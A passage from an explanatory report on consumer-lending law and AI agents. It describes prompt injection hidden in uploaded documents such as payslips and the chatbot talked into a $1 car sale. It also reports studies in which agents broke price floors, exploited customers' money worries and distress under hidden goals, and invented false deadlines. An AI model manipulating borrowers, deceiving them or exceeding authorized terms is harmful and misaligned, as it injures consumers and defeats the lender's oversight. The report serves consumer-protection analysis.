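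Regulation B's list doesn't mention the model's version or settings. The instructions the lender gave the agent may count as written information used in the evaluation, but that is unclear. A lender that wants to be able to investigate a refusal should keep all of these:

| What the lender keeps | What it can establish later | What it still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript and the data the agent fetched | What information the agent had and what it told the applicant | Why the model gave that answer |
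| The instructions, temperature and any seed | The conditions the lender set | The effect of other customers' requests in the same batch |
| The exact version name | Which model answered | How that model would answer again, once the supplier retires it |
| A full copy of the model | How the old model treats the same application when rerun | The exact original answer, if random choices or rounding affected it |

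Han's work on a conventional credit model shows how well version control can work. Retraining the model on more data left its overall accuracy almost unchanged but altered 23 of 1,937 decisions. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%, which changed her outcome from refusal to further review. The new model couldn't be used to explain the old refusal, but the saved copy of the old model reproduced it exactly.

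A lender can get closest to this with an open language model that it runs itself. A small model on Han's own computer, with its version fixed and its temperature at zero, gave its usual answer in all 320 runs. The lender would have to pay for the hardware and give up the leading closed models. A lender that rents a closed model depends on how long the supplier keeps each version available. The four Claude Opus releases in Han's study spanned only 185 days, so a supplier could replace a model several times within the 25 months. The lender should test the reasons for a refusal while the model that produced it is still running, and store the results with the application.

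## Manipulation by applicants and by agents, and who is bound

Two borrowers with the same finances may get different rates because only one of them knows how to press the agent. Unlike random variation, that gap would remain however many times they applied. Agents can also manipulate borrowers. If a lender instructs its agent to sell, the agent may mislead borrowers or make promises that nobody at the lender approved.

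### How applicants can sway an agent

An applicant can repeat a request, describe her hardship or mention a better offer from another lender. These tactics also work on loan officers, and they are lawful if what she says is true. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence an insured bank or a mortgage lender, and the offense does not depend on whether a person or a program receives the statement.

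Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It has no close equivalent among human loan officers. The text may be in the chat or in a document the applicant uploads, such as a bank statement. The model receives both the document and the lender's instructions as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

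Prompt injection is less clearly a false statement. In *Williams v. United States* (1982), the Supreme Court held that depositing a bad check was not a false statement, because a check doesn't assert a fact. An instruction hidden in a payslip might fall outside the false-statement law for the same reason, although prosecutors could still consider charging bank fraud, which covers schemes to defraud a bank.

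Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, found that scripted attempts to win unauthorized concessions succeeded roughly 13% to 17% of the time against simulated bank and car dealer chatbots, compared with 56% for airline support. Zhang counted only the chatbot's first reply and gave it no tools, so the rates for a lender's working system could be quite different.

If a decision engine sets the price, an applicant cannot persuade the agent to lower it. But a manipulated document could lead the agent to send the engine a false income figure, so the lender should check important figures against an independent source, such as the employer's payroll records.

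### How far bargaining agents can be moved

The most detailed evidence on bargaining comes from sales of goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The sellers had instructions never to accept less than wholesale cost. OpenAI's o4-mini broke that rule in 0.3% of cases and the small Qwen2.5 7B in 7.9%. When the buyer's budget was 20% below cost, Qwen's rate rose to almost 18.5%.

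A lender that tells its agent never to offer a rate below 10.5% should therefore expect the agent to break that rule sometimes, particularly if the model is weak, unless ordinary software blocks any lower offer.

Stronger agents also got better prices. A strong buyer paid a weak seller 7% to 14% less than it paid an equally strong seller. A weak buyer facing a strong seller paid only 1% to 2% more. The seller's model affected prices much more than the buyer's model did, which suggests that a lender might gain more from a better agent than a borrower would.

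Some buyers paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. A borrower who tells a lender's agent the highest monthly payment she can afford may be making the same mistake.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also differ. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The company ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, roughly 13% and 12% of the average price of about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

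The participants didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both preferred their results with Haiku. In this market, having the better model mattered more than telling an agent to bargain aggressively, which made no statistically significant difference to prices.

Specialized training may widen the gap. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller desperate for a quick deal. A model trained to bargain scored 0.70 on a measure of economic results, while GPT-5.4, the best closed model in the test, scored 0.38. The trained model closed fewer deals than some rivals but got much better terms. A company could sell borrowers an agent like this, and those who couldn't afford it would pay higher rates.

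### Which law covers a price that depends on skill

ECOA doesn't treat poor negotiating skill or lack of a good AI model as a protected characteristic. If a lender lets its agent negotiate rates, a skilled borrower could pay less than an unskilled one without anyone violating the act.

A claim of disparate treatment would need a different pattern, such as an agent that concedes sooner to men than to women who press equally hard. The lender can check for this by running the same bargaining script under different names.

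The agent might instead respond to everyone in the same way, but some groups could still get worse rates because they bargain less or have less access to good AI. A borrower would then have a disparate impact claim, which would mostly be limited to home loans and to states that still recognize such claims. It would also be hard to prove, because the borrower would have to show that the gap in rates follows race or another protected characteristic. A lender could avoid the problem by making its prices non-negotiable, or by giving every comparable borrower the best rate it has conceded to any of them.

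A borrower might also argue that the practice is unfair under the Consumer Financial Protection Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The lender would reply that she could have avoided the harm by haggling or going to another lender. In 2022 the CFPB took the position that discrimination could itself be an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas rejected that position in 2023.

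Deception is probably a better theory, at least when the agent says something false about the price. Suppose it tells every borrower "That's the best rate I can offer" and then lowers the rate for those who object. The statement was false, and the borrowers who believed it paid more. They wouldn't need to show that they belong to a protected group.

### How agents pressure borrowers

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company gives its chat assistant a goal that customers can't see. They used 15 models and 540 invented situations, including financial ones. For each situation, they recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other.

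In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. When the researchers gave the assistant no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. After they told it to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The customers' messages came in pairs, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." This let the researchers measure how much more often the goal led a model to exploit the customer's situation when she was vulnerable than when she wasn't. The table shows the results for the nine open models:

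| Instruction to the assistant | Replies that pushed the goal | Extra exploitation of distress, in percentage points | Extra exploitation of money worries, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| Pursue the goal | 54.1% | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Pursue the goal but hide it | 26.2% | 0.4, not significant | 10.2 |
| Pursue the goal for a reward | 69.3% | 11.6 | 15.8 |

When the assistants exploited money worries, they mostly described the cost as a saving or an investment. A credit agent could do the same by presenting a longer loan as a way to "free up cash" without mentioning the extra interest.

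Results varied widely by model. Gemini models pushed an openly stated goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 2.1% under any instruction. A lender can therefore choose either a model that resists such instructions or a persuasive one.

The study measured what the assistants wrote, not whether anyone followed their advice. In an earlier experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues, however, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

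Lenders could also end up with a manipulative agent without intending to. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimized seller agents for financial results, and the agents came to set artificial deadlines and make false claims about demand or a product's condition. A lender that tuned its agent only to increase the number of signed loans could get similar behavior, such as falsely warning that a rate expires tonight.

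### The ban on deceptive and abusive practices

Under federal law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The law doesn't require intent, so a lender can't defend a false deadline by saying the model invented it. A correct written contract may not cure the deception either, because the Federal Trade Commission has long held that a misleading first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

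The ban on abusive practices covers some kinds of pressure even when the lender says nothing false. A lender may not take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests, or of her failure to understand a loan's risks and costs. For example, a borrower might say she is too anxious to think clearly, and the agent might reply that accepting a costly extension now would bring her relief. Even if that were true, the agent would be using her distress to sell the extension.

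Regulators can investigate this more easily than outsiders because they can demand the company's instructions to the assistant. Jiang and colleagues trained software that recognized exploitative replies with 83% accuracy from the customer's message and the reply. But when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, the software could barely distinguish exploitation caused by the company's instructions from exploitation caused by the model. Borrowers can't sue under the federal ban, so they depend on regulators or on state consumer protection laws, many of which allow private claims.

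The Truth in Lending Act also generally bars paying a mortgage originator more because a borrower accepted a higher rate. Software receives no pay, so a lender could instruct its AI agent to seek the highest rate without breaking that rule. A supplier that negotiates mortgages through its agent and takes a larger fee for higher rates would face much more legal risk, because a company can be an originator under the act.

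### What an agent must disclose when it quotes a rate

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a lender must give the annual percentage rate (APR) when a caller asks what a fixed-term loan costs. The APR includes interest and most fees, so a five-year, $10,000 loan at 12% with a $500 fee taken out of the proceeds has an APR of about 14.3%. A voice agent may mention the 12% only if it also gives the APR.

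The rule on spoken answers doesn't mention typed chat. A typed quote may count as advertising if the agent sends it to promote loans generally. If it does, a quote that states a monthly payment must also state the APR and the repayment terms. According to the official commentary, messages about one borrower's own loan are not advertising. The borrower's main protection is then the full written disclosure she must receive before she is bound, though a misleading quote could still be legally deceptive.

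For most mortgages, a lender must send the borrower a Loan Estimate within three business days of receiving her name, income, Social Security number, property address, estimated property value and desired loan amount. An agent could collect all six in a few minutes of conversation and so start the deadline. If the agent gives her a written estimate of her own terms before she receives the Loan Estimate, the written estimate must warn her that her actual costs could be higher.

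### Moffatt v. Air Canada and promises nobody approved

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline didn't allow applications after travel.

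Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

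The decision doesn't bind courts in the United States or Canada. The tribunal based it on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on) and didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a lender must honor a loan offer that a language model made without authority.

American law doesn't prevent software from making a contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The dispute would then be about whether the borrower could reasonably treat the agent's message as an offer.

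In 2023, a customer got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He could hardly claim to have believed the offer, and an applicant who used prompt injection would have the same difficulty. The case is harder when a lender's agent offers 12% but the approved rate is 14%, because 12% is believable. If the borrower turned down a 13% loan from another lender because of the offer, she would also have a clear loss.

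Some states require certain loan promises to be in writing. In Texas, for example, a bank's loan agreement for more than $50,000 is generally unenforceable unless it is written and signed. A voice agent's promise to reduce someone's mortgage payments might therefore be unenforceable as a contract there, even if a recording proved that the agent made it.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

A lender might add a notice that its agent can make mistakes and that only the signed agreement is binding. This would strengthen its defense to a contract claim, particularly if the borrower saw the notice before the offer and later signed different terms. It would help less against a deception claim, because regulators consider the overall impression, and small print may not change what a borrower understood from a confident, personal answer.

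A disclaimer shouldn't affect liability under ECOA for discrimination or discouragement. If the agent tells a retired caller not to bother applying, she has no contract to dispute, and the harm comes from the statement itself. Disclaiming everything the agent says could also hurt a lender that relies on the agent to read a required notice aloud, because the lender would have told borrowers not to trust it.

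### When a supplier provides the agent

A lender that rents its agent will usually be liable for what the agent says and will then have to try to recover its losses from the supplier. Suppliers can also be directly liable. The Consumer Financial Protection Act's ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices covers companies that provide a material service to a lender, as well as anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to someone violating the ban. Under ECOA, a supplier that takes part in credit decisions may be a creditor. But Regulation B doesn't hold a creditor responsible for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved in the transaction. A supplier that keeps running its agent unchanged after receiving complaints about it would have difficulty claiming that protection.

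A hiring case shows how a court might extend liability to suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent by screening candidates for them. The ruling concerned employment statutes and didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

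Supervisors are also revising what they expect of banks that use suppliers. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on managing third-party risk, issued for comment on September 11.

### Borrowers who bring their own agents

Consumers have begun to use their own AI agents. In October 2026, CBS News reported that banks had detected these agents inside customers' accounts (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Barmann (2026) reported that banks were already rewriting their terms of service to ban agents such as Meta's Muse (*Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*).

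*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes three large banks' limits on AI agents. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorize, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too.

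Security is a good reason for caution, but the banks also have a commercial interest. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. An agent that compared loans could also threaten their lending profits. The reported limits apply to bank accounts, not loan applications, but a lender could write similar terms for its application chat and have its own AI agent negotiate with borrowers who weren't allowed to use one.

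Banks have also warned customers that they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). Federal law protects consumers from unauthorized transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if it comes from a person to whom the customer gave her login details. A "person" can be a company, so a bank might argue that this exception covers the company running the agent. The exception less clearly applies when someone else tricked the agent through prompt injection.

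The same problem could arise with a loan. If a borrower authorizes her agent to accept an offer of up to 14% and it agrees to 18%, a lender that didn't know about the limit could argue that she is bound because the agent appeared to have authority. Until the courts settle this, a borrower would be wise to let her agent collect offers but accept one herself.

Regulators began to examine these terms in December. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is looking into whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

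*New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that New York's regulators are asking who pays for the credit card recommendations that AI assistants make. If a card issuer pays the company behind an assistant, a consumer may think the assistant is working for her when it is favoring the issuer's card. The CFPB's withdrawn circular on steering addressed the same conflict of interest.
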